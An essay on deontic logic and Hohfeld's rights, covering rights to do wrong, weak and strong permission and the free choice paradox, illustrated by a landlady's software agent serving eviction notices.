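# Moral Permission and Obligation, and What They Mean for Autonomous Agents

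## What permission, obligation and a right each mean

Permission, obligation and rights are the basic notions that law, morality and institutional rules use to regulate conduct. An obligation requires something of an actor (anyone or anything that acts). A permission allows an actor to do something. A right is an entitlement, which may concern what its holder does or what others do. People often don't distinguish these notions in ordinary speech. A person who says "I have a right to do it" may mean that she would breach no duty by doing it, that nobody may stop her, or that her act will have legal effect. Her listeners may also take her to mean that the act is a good idea. Two bodies of work help separate these meanings. Deontic logic studies how statements about obligation and permission follow from one another. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the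 American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) sorted legal rights by what they imply for other people, and most later writing on both moral and legal rights builds on his work.

These differences matter in practice when an agent acts for someone else. Suppose a landlady lets several flats. Her leases and local law allow her to end a tenancy by written notice once the rent is two months overdue, and neither makes an exception for illness. She authorises an agent to serve notice on tenants in arrears. The agent might be a clerk at a letting office, or software that reads the rent ledger and then chooses and takes the next steps itself. One of the tenants in arrears is in hospital. The landlady is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The tenant is a third party, someone who is affected by the agent's act but is neither principal nor agent.

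### The traditional scheme

Deontic logicians commonly take one notion as basic and define the others from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation. Let p describe an act, such as "the agent serves the notice", and let not-p describe its omission. Then:

- p is permitted if not-p is not obligatory;
- p is forbidden if not-p is obligatory;
- p is optional if neither p nor not-p is obligatory.

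Definitions of this kind go back at least to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century. They put every act in exactly one of three classes: obligatory, optional or forbidden. An act is permitted if it is either obligatory or optional.

Someone who must return a friend's car by noon is also permitted to return it by noon, since she has no obligation to keep it. If she borrowed it half charged, she is also permitted to return it fully charged. Both acts are permitted, although returning the car is obligatory and charging it is optional. In conversation, "you may" usually implies "and you need not", but in this scheme "permitted" does not. Saying that the landlady's agent is permitted to serve the notice therefore leaves open whether the agent must serve it. That depends on whether the agent is also permitted to leave it unserved.

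An optional act can still be better or worse than the alternatives, although logicians have often labelled such acts "indifferent". Buying the friend dinner on top of returning the car, for example, is optional but also kind. The scheme sorts acts by whether the rules require or forbid them, and doesn't rank the acts that remain.

Placing every act in exactly one of the three classes requires the assumption that obligations never conflict, meaning that p and not-p are never both obligatory. The definitions alone guarantee that every act falls into at least one class and that an optional act is neither obligatory nor forbidden. They do not rule out an act that is both obligatory and forbidden, and therefore obligatory yet not permitted. People who have made incompatible promises may feel that they are in this position, and the assumption is more plausible for some kinds of obligation than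 for others.

The scheme also leaves out whom the actor owes an obligation to and whether other people may prevent a permitted act. Hohfeld's analysis covers both.

### Hohfeld's four positions

Hohfeld complained that judges and scholars used the word "right" for four different legal relations and switched between them mid-argument. Each relation holds between two parties, so whenever A has one of the four positions, B has a matching one, called its correlative.

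| A's position | What it means | B's correlative position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | B must do something, or refrain from it, and owes this to A | Duty |
| Privilege | A has no duty to B not to do the act | No-right |
| Power | A can, by an act of her own, change B's claims, duties, privileges or powers | Liability |
| Immunity | B cannot change A's claims, duties, privileges or powers | Disability |

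Hohfeld illustrated claims and privileges with a plot of land. If X owns it, X has a claim that Y stay off, and Y has a duty to X to stay off. X also has the privilege of entering, which means only that he has no duty to stay off. "Liability" means exposure to a change in one's legal position. A citizen liable for jury service, for example, has no duty to serve until the court summons him.

A privilege to do something rules out only a duty not to do it. Hohfeld imagined that X contracts with Y to go onto X's own land. With respect to Y, X then has both a privilege and a duty to enter, just as an obligatory act is also permitted in the traditional scheme. In *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026) give each ordered pair of parties its own obligation operator, read as "a has a duty towards b that ...". They define a's privilege with respect to b as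 the absence of a duty towards b to do the opposite. A privilege is thus a weak permission, meaning the absence of a prohibition, relative to a particular person.

A privilege is held toward a particular party, so a person can have it toward one party and lack it toward another. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), who applied Hohfeld's legal scheme to morality, observed that she had a privilege toward her reader of trampling Bloggs's roses, because she owed the reader no duty to spare them. She had no such privilege toward Bloggs, to whom she did owe that duty.

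A privilege therefore implies nothing about what other people must do. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to keep out of his way. X wrongs none of them by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that X gets nothing does not wrong X. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, Lord Lindley had reasoned from a man's liberty to deal with others to a general duty on everyone not to prevent him. Hohfeld pointed out that the liberty does not imply the duty. Whether the law should impose such a duty is a question of justice and policy, and Hohfeld thought judges should argue it as one.

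Thomson accepted the logic and defended Lindley's English. As most people use the phrase, a person who is "at liberty" to do something has a privilege as regards everyone and also a set of claims against certain kinds of interference. Snatching the salad away would infringe those claims, but singing so beautifully that the eater forgets his salad would not. She called such a bundle a cluster-right, and blamed Hohfeld's failure to see one in Lindley's words on "infatuation with his own taxonomy of rights". She also thought that people who say "help yourself" normally give away a claim to non-interference along with the privilege. She is probably right about usage, and that explains why the bad inference is so tempting, because in most everyday cases its conclusion happens to be true. Legal protections make it more tempting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* points out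 that a pedestrian may have no specific claim to walk down the street, yet the laws against assault, harassment and false imprisonment largely secure her walk. But these protections are additions to the privilege, and anyone who relies on them needs to check that they exist.

A claim implies nothing about what its holder should do. Hohfeld showed this with a variation on the salad case, in which X owns the salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X still has a claim that Y leave the salad alone, but no longer has the privilege, as regards Y, of eating it. Y's duty to leave the salad alone has no bearing on whether X may eat it. For the same reason, someone can have a claim that others not interfere with an act she has a duty not to do. Philosophers call this a right to do wrong.

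Freedom to choose requires two privileges, one to act and one to refrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that a person with no duty to join a protest march and no duty to stay away has discretion over whether to join. A conscript has the privilege of enlisting, because he has no duty not to enlist, but he has no privilege of staying at home. Some legal theorists call his position a half-liberty. In the traditional scheme, enlisting is permitted for him but not optional. When someone describes an act as "within her rights", it is often unclear whether she has both privileges or only the privilege of doing it.

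Powers and immunities concern changes to claims, duties and privileges. A captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a duty to scrub it and takes away his privilege of not doing so. People also exercise powers when they promise, consent, sell, waive a claim or appoint an agent. Hohfeld described agency as the grant of legal powers to the agent, with matching liabilities for the principal. He warned that "authority" is ambiguous in this setting, because people use it both for what happens between principal and agent and for the powers and privileges that result.

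A person can have a power without having the privilege of using it. A landowner who has contracted with Y not to sell to Z can still transfer the land to Z, but he breaches his duty to Y by doing so. The old English rule of market overt provides a starker example. Under this rule, a buyer in an open market could acquire good title even to stolen goods, so a thief had the power to pass on ownership but plainly no privilege of doing so.

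### The landlady's "right to evict"

In these terms, the landlady has, above all, a power to end the tenancy by serving a valid notice. Doing so also ends the tenant's privilege of living in the flat and gives him a duty to leave when the notice runs out. Until she serves it, he has a liability, which means that she can change his position in this way, but he has no duty to leave.

The landlady has the privilege of serving the notice, because she has no duty to the tenant to refrain. If she has also promised nobody that she will serve it, she has a second privilege, that of not serving it. Together, the two privileges give her discretion over whether to serve the notice.

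She also has claims. When the notice runs out, she will have a claim that the tenant leave, and until then other people have a duty to her not to intercept her letters. Her claim to the overdue rent is separate and would survive the end of the tenancy. She also has an immunity, because the tenant cannot extinguish her power merely by objecting to it. A creditor similarly has a claim to payment, privileges to collect or not to collect, a power to forgive the debt, and an immunity against other people forgiving it on the creditor's behalf.

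The landlady could have some parts of this right without the others. If she had promised the tenant in the spring not to give notice before the new year, a notice served in October might still be legally valid, but she would wrong him by serving it. If her mortgage contract required her to remove tenants in arrears, she would lose the privilege, with respect to the lender, of not evicting him, and her "right to evict" would be a half-liberty like the conscript's. In this case she has made neither commitment. None of the listed parts is a duty to serve the notice, and the tenant's stay in hospital doesn't change any of them.

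### Duties to someone, and what one ought to do

Hohfeld's duties are always owed to someone. Thomson called duty a "two-hat" concept because it attaches both to the person who has the duty and to the person to whom she owes it. "Ought" is a "one-hat" concept because it attaches only to the person who ought to act. To show that the two concepts differ, Thomson supposed that A has given B permission to enter A's land, but B has promised C to stay off it. B then has a duty to C to stay off, but no such duty to A. "B ought to stay off the land" cannot mean both "B has a duty to A to stay off" and "B has a duty to C to stay off", because those two statements have different meanings.

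Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, similarly distinguishes judgements of the form "X has a duty to Y to do A" from plain judgements of the form "X has a duty to do A". He identifies the plain ones with the obligations and permissions of deontic logic. Someone who fails in a duty to another person wrongs that person, but people can also do wrong without wronging anyone. Thompson's example is a lie told in answer to an unjustly intrusive question, which may shame the liar although the intruder has no complaint. A rich person's failure to give to charity may be a clearer example, because rich people have a duty to give some of their money but don't owe it to any particular charity or recipient.

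We can tell whom a duty is owed to by who can forgive a breach of it. In an example from de Kenessey's early draft *Distinguishing Directed Obligation*, somebody stamps on a child's sandcastle. Any bystander can be indignant, but only the child can forgive. The draft also distinguishes both kinds of obligation from what one ought to do all things considered, which is the right answer to the question "what to do?". De Kenessey writes that he ought to floss his teeth, but he has no obligation to anyone to do it, and nobody is in a position to demand it of him.

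Philosophers disagree about whether a person who has an obligation to someone always ought to fulfil it. De Kenessey thinks so. He argues that if someone has an obligation to you, you may blame them if they fail to fulfil it without an excuse. But you cannot coherently blame them if they had sufficient reason to act as they did. For instance, stamping on your sandcastle might have been the only way to scare off a poisonous snake that was about to attack you. De Kenessey concludes that in that case they had no obligation to you to leave the castle alone.

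Thomson's view fits the aftermath of such cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a starving man who takes a pie from a stranger's window sill. He may take it, but he should still apologise, and pay for the pie if he can. This is easier to explain if he had a duty to the owner that his hunger outweighed than if he had no duty. Thomson says that he infringes the owner's right without violating it. De Kenessey could answer that taking the pie creates a new duty to make amends, but he would then have to explain why the man owes amends to someone who had no claim against him. De Kenessey's argument does support the weaker conclusion that blaming the man would be inappropriate. Hohfeld's definition of a claim doesn't settle the matter, since it specifies to whom an actor has a duty but not how much the duty weighs. It therefore seems best to treat a duty to someone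 as a strong but outweighable consideration in deciding what one ought to do.

This also helps with conflicting obligations. Duties to different people often conflict. For example, a man might promise one colleague that he will be in his office at four and promise another that he will not. The logic of Markovich and colleagues can represent this because it has no axiom linking duties to one person with duties to another. They assume that duties to the same person never conflict, but Thomson doubts even that, since a sufficiently forgetful person could make both promises to one colleague. The principle that obligations never conflict is much easier to accept for the final "ought", which is supposed to give one answer after all the duties have been weighed. Some philosophers reject it there too, but the three classes of obligatory, optional and forbidden are most useful for this final "ought".

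If the landlady's agent is software, saying that it ought to hold a notice back states a standard for its conduct. Philosophers dispute whether the duty behind that standard belongs to the software or to the people who build and deploy it. On the second reading, "the software ought to wait" is short for saying that those people ought to make it wait. Thomson's account of claims and duties is compatible with either reading, since she expressly leaves open whether things other than human beings have duties. But she does show why a mere absence of duties would settle very little. By Hohfeld's definition, her reader's left shoe has privileges as regards everything in the universe, because a shoe has no duties to anything. If software has no duties either, it has every privilege in the same empty sense, and the landlady and her tenant still need to know which notices it should send.

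## Rights that protect wrong choices

People sometimes say that a speech was vile but that the speaker had every right to make it. If this right were a privilege, and nothing else gave the speaker a duty to keep silent, these people would be contradicting themselves, since a wrong speech is one that the speaker has a duty not to make. The English political philosopher William Godwin thought that no proposition could be more absurd than that there is a right to do wrong. *Oikeus toimia väärin?* (Laitinen, 2012), a defence of such a right written in Finnish, lists others who rejected it, including Abraham Lincoln, who argued that nobody could have a right to hold slaves if slavery was wrong, and the philosophers John Mackie and David Lyons, who defined moral rights so that they cover only right acts.

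The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended the opposite view in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). Mautner (1993) found the idea in the work of Francis Hutcheson, who became a professor in Glasgow in 1730, but the modern debate starts from Waldron. Most of his examples are undramatic: a lottery winner gives nothing to charity, somebody works for an organisation with racist leanings, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters, an athlete competes in a racially segregated event, and a man is rude in a railway carriage. In each case the person seems to act wrongly, but it also seems that nobody may stop them.

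Waldron argues that each of these people has a claim that others not interfere, much like Hohfeld's salad owner after he contracted never to eat his salad.

The phrase "a right to do wrong" is therefore a little misleading. Herstein (2015), in *A Legal Right to Do Legal Wrong*, points out that it suggests permission to act, when the holder has a right that other people not interfere. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made a similar point about ordinary disputes. He held that a person who says "I have a right to do it" isn't saying that the act is not wrong: "He is claiming that the other has a duty not to interfere." This doesn't cover everything people mean by the phrase, since they also use it to deny that they are doing anything wrong, but it fits well when somebody is already trying to stop them.

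A claim against interference also gives its holder no reason to act. Some philosophers had held that having a right to do something makes doing it reasonable, and therefore not wrong. According to a summary by Pomona College, Waldron replied that rights give people permission, not reasons. Strictly, as Herstein says, a bare claim gives neither permission nor reasons. In Laitinen's example, a man's right to smash his own stereo gives him no reason to smash it.

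Waldron defended ordinary rights, such as the right to free expression, that cover some wrong acts. He did not defend a general right to do whatever is wrong. Wright (2009), in the master's thesis *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, shows that such a right would be self-defeating. Interfering with the exercise of a right is wrong, so the general right would protect the interference too.

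This answers Godwin's charge of contradiction. Philosophers can still follow Mackie and Lyons and reserve the word "right" for right acts, but they will then need another word for the rude passenger's moral protection against being thrown off the train.

### Cases that raise no puzzle

Some apparent rights to do wrong involve two standards, law and morality. Most common-law countries impose no general duty to rescue a stranger in grave danger, even when the rescue would be safe and easy. Someone who walks past a drowning man there may have a legal right to do something morally wrong. Someone who breaks an unjust law in protest may have a moral right to act illegally. Neither case is paradoxical, because law and morality can differ. Waldron's thesis that people can have a moral right to do moral wrong is harder to accept, because it applies only one standard.

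Herstein found the same structure within a single legal system. A diplomat has a legal duty to obey the laws of the host country, but its authorities cannot prosecute her for breaking them, and often its courts cannot hold her liable for damages either. Her protection is largely an immunity in Hohfeld's sense, whereas Waldron had spoken of claims. The philosopher David Enoch defends moral rights to do wrong, but in *A right to violate one's duty* (2002) he suggested very tentatively that legal systems may have reason never to create legal ones. Herstein replied that diplomacy plainly benefits from the diplomat's right.

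Other examples may involve acts that are bad but not forbidden, a category the traditional scheme allows. Perhaps the rude passenger breaches no duty. He would then have a privilege of being rude as well as a claim against being thrown off, and his fellow passengers could still think badly of him. Waldron's wording invites this reading because, as Wright notices, Waldron counts an act as "prohibited" if it is open to moral criticism, which puts rudeness in the same class as theft. The reading accounts for some of Waldron's examples but not all of them. It works well for the passenger and fairly well for the lottery winner, but it is much less convincing for the campaign worker, since most people would say that she has a duty not to manipulate voters.

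### Whether rights have to cover wrong choices

The argument so far shows only that there can be a right to do wrong. Waldron also argued that there must be such rights, given what rights are for.

Waldron's argument starts from the generality of rights. People establish a right to free speech by showing that choice in this area of life is important, not by adding up the morally acceptable speeches. They then infer that nobody may silence a particular speaker. Waldron listed the areas that liberals have come to treat as important: political activity, intimate relationships, public expression of opinion, association with others, taking part in the organisations that govern one's life, and choice of occupation. People decide what sort of person to be through their choices in these areas.

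Waldron then considered what would remain if rights covered no wrong acts. He divided acts into those morality requires, those it prohibits, and those it is indifferent to. If morality requires one option, the alternatives are wrong, so a right that excluded them would leave nothing to choose. The only choices left are between indifferent acts, which Waldron called "the banalities and trivia of human life". Muñoz's *The Right to Do Wrong* gives the example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Nobody needs a right to protect that choice, so Waldron concluded that rights worth having must protect some wrong choices.

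The weak point in Waldron's argument is his division of acts into three classes. Wright objects that Waldron treats every act there is moral reason to do as required, and so leaves out acts that are good but not required, such as being polite to strangers. If there are such acts, then excluding wrong acts still leaves people a choice between good acts and neutral ones. Choices between morally neutral options can also matter a great deal, as in Wright's example of someone who becomes a philosopher instead of entering the family business. Jorgensen (2017) makes both points against Waldron in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, arguing that people can develop their moral character by choosing among permitted acts of differing moral value, and can shape their lives by choosing among morally indifferent options that differ enough in other ways.

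These objections seem to me to refute the claim that there must be a right to do wrong.

They do not refute the weaker claim that there can be a right to do wrong, and defenders since Waldron have mostly made more modest arguments from autonomy. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the right to do wrong*, argues that people need some protected choice to do wrong in order to live autonomously and shape their own moral character. Someone who supports good causes only because nobody would let her support a bad one has had little part in forming her own character.

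One difficulty is that being able to do wrong is different from having a right to do it. An honest person deserves credit for not stealing, even though shopkeepers are allowed to stop thieves. So the value of choosing well cannot by itself show that others must not interfere. A defender of the right must also show that interference does particular damage in certain areas of life, such as politics or friendship, and the damage is a matter of degree. Herstein accepts much of this, but argues that no objection shows a moral right to do moral wrong to be incoherent. In his view, some objections limit how often, and how strongly, autonomy supports such a right.

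Wright also asks why, if rights exist to serve autonomy, we should not judge each time whether a choice serves it. Joining a racist group that shuts out other points of view probably does nothing for the joiner's autonomy. Wright's answer borrows from rule utilitarianism, the view that people bring about the best results by following good general rules instead of calculating case by case. An outsider rarely knows how stopping someone would affect her, and he easily mistakes his own distaste for concern about her good. Marching with the racists may confirm a woman's prejudices, or she may meet frightened children on the route and give her prejudices up. Because people judge these effects badly, Wright thinks they do better to decide in advance which areas of choice to protect. He admits that this defence is hard to extend to people who know they are doing wrong.

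Jorgensen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar material. On her view, the intuition that people have a right to do wrong comes from a principle of caution, because wrongly interfering and wrongly holding back carry unequal risks. A bystander should hold back because he might be mistaken, even if the wrongdoer has no claim against him. A case without doubt can test this view. Suppose the lottery winner admits that he has a duty to give, everyone agrees with him, and a neighbour takes the money from his account and sends it to famine relief. The neighbour still seems to wrong him. The winner's ownership of the money can explain that, but caution can't, since nobody is in doubt. A reader who thinks the neighbour did nothing wrong, however, will find no support here for Waldron.

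The political theorist William Galston objected to Waldron in 1983 on more fundamental grounds. Laitinen explains this type of objection with a comparison. A quadrilateral can be more than a metre high and less than a metre wide, but a square cannot, because its height and width are equal. Similarly, "a right" and "a right act" may be different notions, but the facts that give people moral rights may be so closely tied to the facts that make acts right that no one ever has a moral right to act wrongly. This objection doesn't depend on showing that the phrase "a right to do wrong" contradicts itself.

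Waldron wrote a rejoinder the same year, and his original argument already suggests one. Manipulating voters is wrong because of what it does to them, while shutting the campaign worker out of politics is wrong because political activity is important in her life. There is no evident reason why these different facts should always support the same verdict. Laitinen also thinks that the connection between rights and right acts is loose enough to allow rights to do wrong, and he reports Enoch's stronger view that anyone who takes moral rights seriously has to accept them. He warns, though, that the arguments on both sides are only as strong as the moral views behind them.

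### How much wrongdoing a right protects

Even defenders of a right to do wrong don't think it protects every wrong. Lincoln's slaveholder violates the claims of the people he enslaves, and on Waldron's view he has no claim against others interfering. The standard examples are wrongs that don't violate anyone else's rights, or that violate them less clearly.

In *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, Callaghan (2022) would narrow the range further by having rights protect only acts about which people can reasonably disagree morally. Unquestionably permissible acts don't normally need a right, and his proposal gives no protection to unquestionably impermissible ones. It still leaves some rights to do wrong in place if an act can be wrong even though reasonable people disagree about it. But it would withdraw protection from the lottery winner whose duty everyone, including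 him, acknowledges. The difference between limiting the idea and rejecting it is small enough that Herstein lists the philosopher Gerhard Øverland among its critics, while Laitinen lists him among the defenders of a limited version.

According to the class notes in Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a student raised a different doubt. She argued that a man who says racist things has a right not to be bludgeoned, but that this is not a right to say them. Other people are free to talk over him, for example, and so defeat his purpose.

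Herstein's account of legal rights offers a reply to both halves of this. He agrees that a ban on one method of enforcement doesn't create a right to do wrong. American police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect who poses no danger, but the suspect still has no right to flee. A right to do wrong has to block interference that would normally be legitimate, and it has to be meant to protect the choice in question. The right to enter a gardening shop is not a right to make a bomb from the fertiliser sold there, even if it makes bomb-making easier. But a right to do wrong need not block every kind of interference. So the racist speaker has such a right if, for example, officials may order people to stop other wrongs but may not order him to stop speaking, even though hecklers may talk over him.

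### Criticism and stigma

These rights protect against only some kinds of interference and leave room for other kinds of pressure. In *The Right to Do Wrong*, Osiel (2019) argues that shame, outrage and stigma do much to restrain people where the law does not. American law allows people to disinherit their children arbitrarily, collect looted art and utter hateful slurs, but common morality, by which Osiel means a community's shared moral beliefs, condemns all three. On his account, the law can grant such broad rights partly because people expect social penalties for abusing them.

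Bankruptcy is Osiel's clearest case. People who cannot pay their debts may need a fresh start, but bankruptcy may also attract people who could pay and merely find it convenient. Courts could tell the two groups apart by examining every applicant's choices and assets, as some countries' courts do, but this is intrusive. Stigma discourages opportunists without such an investigation, but it also falls on people who went bankrupt through no fault of their own, some of whom are shunned at church. Muñoz, who reviewed the book, stresses that Osiel doesn't claim that stigma is generally better than regulation. Osiel does warn that when people see others flouting shared standards too openly, they tend to demand tighter legal limits on the right itself.

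Osiel also thinks that talk of rights regularly derails public arguments. When developers planned a Muslim cultural centre near the site of the World Trade Center, critics said that building it there was insensitive to the families of those killed on 11 September 2001. Many defenders replied that the developers had a right to build. Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, answered the actual complaint by describing the centre as a beacon of openness. In Muñoz's more everyday example, a friend tells you that you should get a flu shot. You don't win the argument by saying that you have a right to decide what happens to your body, because you may well have that right and still be making a foolish decision.

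### The landlady and her software

Suppose it would be morally wrong for a landlady to serve notice on her tenant while he is in hospital. The lease and local law allow the notice, so she would be using a legal right to do something morally wrong. Whether she also has a moral right to do it depends on whether owners have a moral claim to decide who lives in their property, and how far that claim extends.

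The tenant may not intercept the landlord's letter, and his friends may not threaten her, falsify her rent ledger or break into her software. These acts would normally be wrong whatever the letter contained, so by Herstein's test their wrongness shows only that she has the protections everyone has. Her right matters more for milder interference. A nephew who posts her letters might reasonably withhold one that contained a fraud. But if ending the tenancy is her decision, he may not secretly keep the notice, although he can hand it back and refuse to post it.

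The tenant can still ask for more time and tell the landlord that she is behaving badly. Neighbours can say the same, offer to pay the arrears, or decide never to rent from her. They can also campaign for a law that protects tenants in hospital, because her immunity protects her right from the tenant's objections but not from the legislature. If she had promised him to wait until the new year, he could go further and demand that she keep her word.

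The landlady's right to serve the notice is a reason for others not to stop her, but it doesn't answer a neighbour who asks whether she should serve it. She might tell him that she can't pay her own mortgage without the rent, or that the tenant has ignored several offers to let them pay in instalments. These reasons bear on whether serving the notice is wrong at all.

Waldron and his critics were writing about people, so applying their arguments to software agents requires inference. The autonomy argument rests on an interest in directing one's own life and becoming a certain sort of person. Software that reads a ledger and chooses which notice to send next makes choices, but that doesn't show that it has a life for those choices to shape. Wright's defence has the same starting point, since it concerns people's mistakes about what would serve another person's autonomy. Neither argument is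 limited to human beings, so both would cover a machine with the relevant interest. Jorgensen's principle of caution might give people a reason not to override reliable software hastily, but that reason would depend on the likely results and would not give the software a claim.

Even if an agent had a life of its own, that would not give it a right to serve the landlady's notices. A human clerk doing the same job would not have that right either. Choice of occupation is on Waldron's list, so others should let the clerk decide whether to work for such a landlady. But the landlady doesn't wrong the clerk by telling her not to send a notice. The power to end the tenancy belongs to the landlady, and the clerk's interest in shaping her own life doesn't give the clerk a claim to use that power.

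The autonomy argument therefore supports, at most, a protection for the principal's choice. A neighbour who disables the software interferes with the landlady, and she may complain, but she can switch it off herself without wronging it. The strength of her complaint may depend on how much she had decided herself. If she read the tenant's file and chose to end the tenancy, the neighbour overrides her decision. If the software picked the tenant from the ledger and she never learned that he was in hospital, a neighbour who delays the notice for an hour to tell her interferes much less with her choice, and may even help her make the choice that the right is supposed to protect. Her claim doesn't oblige anyone to help her in either case, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may serve the notice for her.

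## Unforbidden acts, granted permissions and how language models read them

An agent deciding what it may do for the landlady will look first at her instructions. Suppose they say that it may serve notice on tenants in arrears, that it may send them reminders first, and that it must not enter the flats. While preparing the notice for the tenant in hospital, the agent finds his sister's address in the file, because he named her as his emergency contact. A letter to her about the arrears might get them paid. The instructions don't mention relatives. Suppose the lease and the law don't forbid the letter either.

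One person might say that the agent may write to the sister because nothing forbids it, and another that it may not, because nobody said it could. They are using two different notions of permission.

### Weak and strong permission

An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if a rule or authority expressly permits it, or if its permission follows from one that was expressly granted. Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of modern deontic logic, drew this distinction in *Norm and Action* (1963). On his account, an authority that gives a strong permission has considered the act and decided to allow it, whereas an act can be weakly permitted because nobody has thought about it. The landlady's agent has a strong permission to send reminders, but at most a weak permission to write to the sister.

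The agent breaks no rule in either case, but the difference matters when somebody changes the rules. Suppose the manager of the letting office, who answers to the landlady, tells the agent not to contact tenants' relatives. If the landlady had said nothing about relatives, the manager's ban ends the weak permission. If she had expressly allowed letters to relatives, the ban contradicts her, and somebody has to work out whose instruction to follow. Unlike silence, an express permission can also make an exception to a ban, as in "don't discuss tenants' accounts with anyone, but you may write to their emergency contacts".

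It isn't always clear which kind of permission a speaker has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You may park here for one hour". An official can use this sentence to grant permission, while a passer-by can use it to report an existing regulation. If a colleague tells the agent "you may write to the sister", she might be passing on the landlady's permission, or she might mean only that she has found no rule against it. In the second case, the agent has learned nothing it could not have read for itself.

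### What silence allows

People who write instructions can settle in advance how an agent should treat acts they did not mention. An open rule allows whatever is not forbidden, while a closed rule allows only what is granted. The two rules give the same result for every act the landlady mentioned, but different results for the letter, which she did not mention.

| Act | What the instructions contain | Open rule | Closed rule |
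|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the tenant a reminder | A permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Entering his flat | A prohibition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Writing to his sister | Nothing | Allowed | Forbidden |

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin explained why the open rule can look like a truism that needs no one's approval. If "allowed" means weakly permitted, the rule means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. This is true of any instructions, but it doesn't show that anyone has approved the letter. If "allowed" means strongly permitted, the rule makes a claim that is true of some bodies of rules and false of others. The landlady can make it true by telling the agent to treat her silence as consent, but the agent can't infer it from her silence alone.

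Somebody has to adopt the closed rule too, since it amounts to a general prohibition on everything the landlady did not list. The rule also needs careful wording. The landlady has not expressly permitted the agent either to write to the sister or to leave her alone, so the rule, taken literally, forbids both. People who favour such a rule presumably mean that the agent is free to do nothing unless an instruction requires it to act.

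Before applying either rule, the agent has to decide whether the instructions already cover the act. A ban on "disclosing tenants' affairs" would cover the letter without mentioning sisters. A permission to "take reasonable steps to recover arrears" might also cover it. The two rules give different answers only for acts that remain unsettled after this interpretation.

The agent could also treat the matter as undecided, an option missing from the traditional scheme, in which every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing a person's search data, which may have been legally undecided before any law dealt with the practice. Logicians can represent such gaps by adding an operator that means "according to these rules". It may then be true that, according to the landlady's instructions, the letter is obligatory, optional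 or forbidden, even though the instructions don't settle which. An agent that recognises this gap has a reason to ask her, which it would lack if it applied the open or the closed rule, because either rule would already give it an answer.

Neither rule suits every agent. The open rule requires the landlady to foresee and forbid each harmful act, while the closed rule requires her to foresee and grant each useful one. She will miss some in either case. The closed rule is safer if the agent could do serious damage before anyone noticed, or if third parties would suffer the harm. The open rule makes more sense if mistakes do little harm and the agent has good judgement. Many legal systems apply something like the open rule to private citizens and the closed rule to officials, who need a legal basis for what they do to others. The landlady's agent is in some ways closer to an official, since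 it uses powers that belong to somebody else.

### Free choice permission

Strong permissions have a logical problem of their own. Suppose the landlady adds, "You may email the tenant or phone him." The agent will conclude that it may email him and that it may phone him. Philosophers call this a free choice permission, and Hans Kamp's *Free Choice Permission* (1973) is a classic discussion of it. Under the free choice principle, if "p or q" is permitted, then p is permitted and q is permitted. It doesn't follow that the agent may do both. If the landlady lets the agent offer the tenant an extra month or a discount, it would be wrong to offer him both.

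The principle can't simply be added to standard deontic logic, the system that most work in the field starts from, even though it seems obvious. Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. The first is that obligations never conflict. The second is that if p and "if p then q" are both obligatory, so is q. The third is that anything provable by logic alone is obligatory, which logicians accept mainly because it is convenient. These principles imply a rule called inheritance, which says that if p is obligatory and logically implies q, then q is obligatory.

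Now let p be "the agent emails the tenant" and let q be "the agent changes the tenant's locks".

1. If p, then p or q. (This follows from the meaning of "or".)
2. If not-(p or q), then not-p. (From 1.)
3. If not-(p or q) is obligatory, then not-p is obligatory. (From 2, by inheritance.)
4. If p is permitted, then "p or q" is permitted. (From 3, because an act is permitted when its omission is not obligatory.)
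5. p is permitted. (The landlady said so.)
6. "p or q" is permitted. (From 4 and 5.)
7. If "p or q" is permitted, then p is permitted and q is permitted. (The free choice principle.)
8. q is permitted. (From 6 and 7.)

The agent has derived permission to change the locks from the landlady's permission to send an email. Since q could be any act, the same reasoning would make every act permitted once one act is.

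The free choice principle makes standard deontic logic inconsistent. The system already proves that logical truths are obligatory and therefore permitted, so the argument can start from one of them, without line 5. If q is a contradiction, such as "the agent both emails the tenant and does not email him", the argument shows that q is permitted, but the system counts it as forbidden.

Inheritance also causes problems even without the free choice principle. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed in 1941 that an obligation to post a letter would imply an obligation to post it or burn it. A person who burned the letter would then have met the second obligation.

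### Ways to block the derivation

Some philosophers would reject line 7. They accept that people draw free choice conclusions but think this is because of how people talk, not because of logic. If the landlady allowed only emails, saying "email or phone" would be misleading, so the agent assumes that she allows both. Defenders of inheritance similarly reply to Ross that someone who knows that John ought to post the letter would not say merely that he ought to post it or burn it.

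Speakers can cancel the free choice conclusion, which supports this view. A colleague might say, "You may email him or phone him, but I forget which she said." This makes sense, and it doesn't tell the agent that it may phone. But the colleague is reporting a permission. If the landlady used the same words to grant one, the agent wouldn't know what she had granted. The explanation therefore works better for reports than for grants, where free choice matters most.

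Other logicians reject line 3 by giving up inheritance. In neighbourhood semantics, a framework for such logics, each situation has its own list of obligatory propositions, and the list need not include everything those propositions imply. The weakest logic of this kind keeps only a rule of replacement, which allows logically equivalent statements to be swapped. This blocks the derivation above, but the free choice principle still leads to unwanted permissions. "The agent emails the tenant" is logically equivalent to "the agent emails him and changes his locks, or emails him and doesn't change his locks". If the first is permitted, then by replacement so is the second, and by free choice the agent may email the tenant and change his locks.

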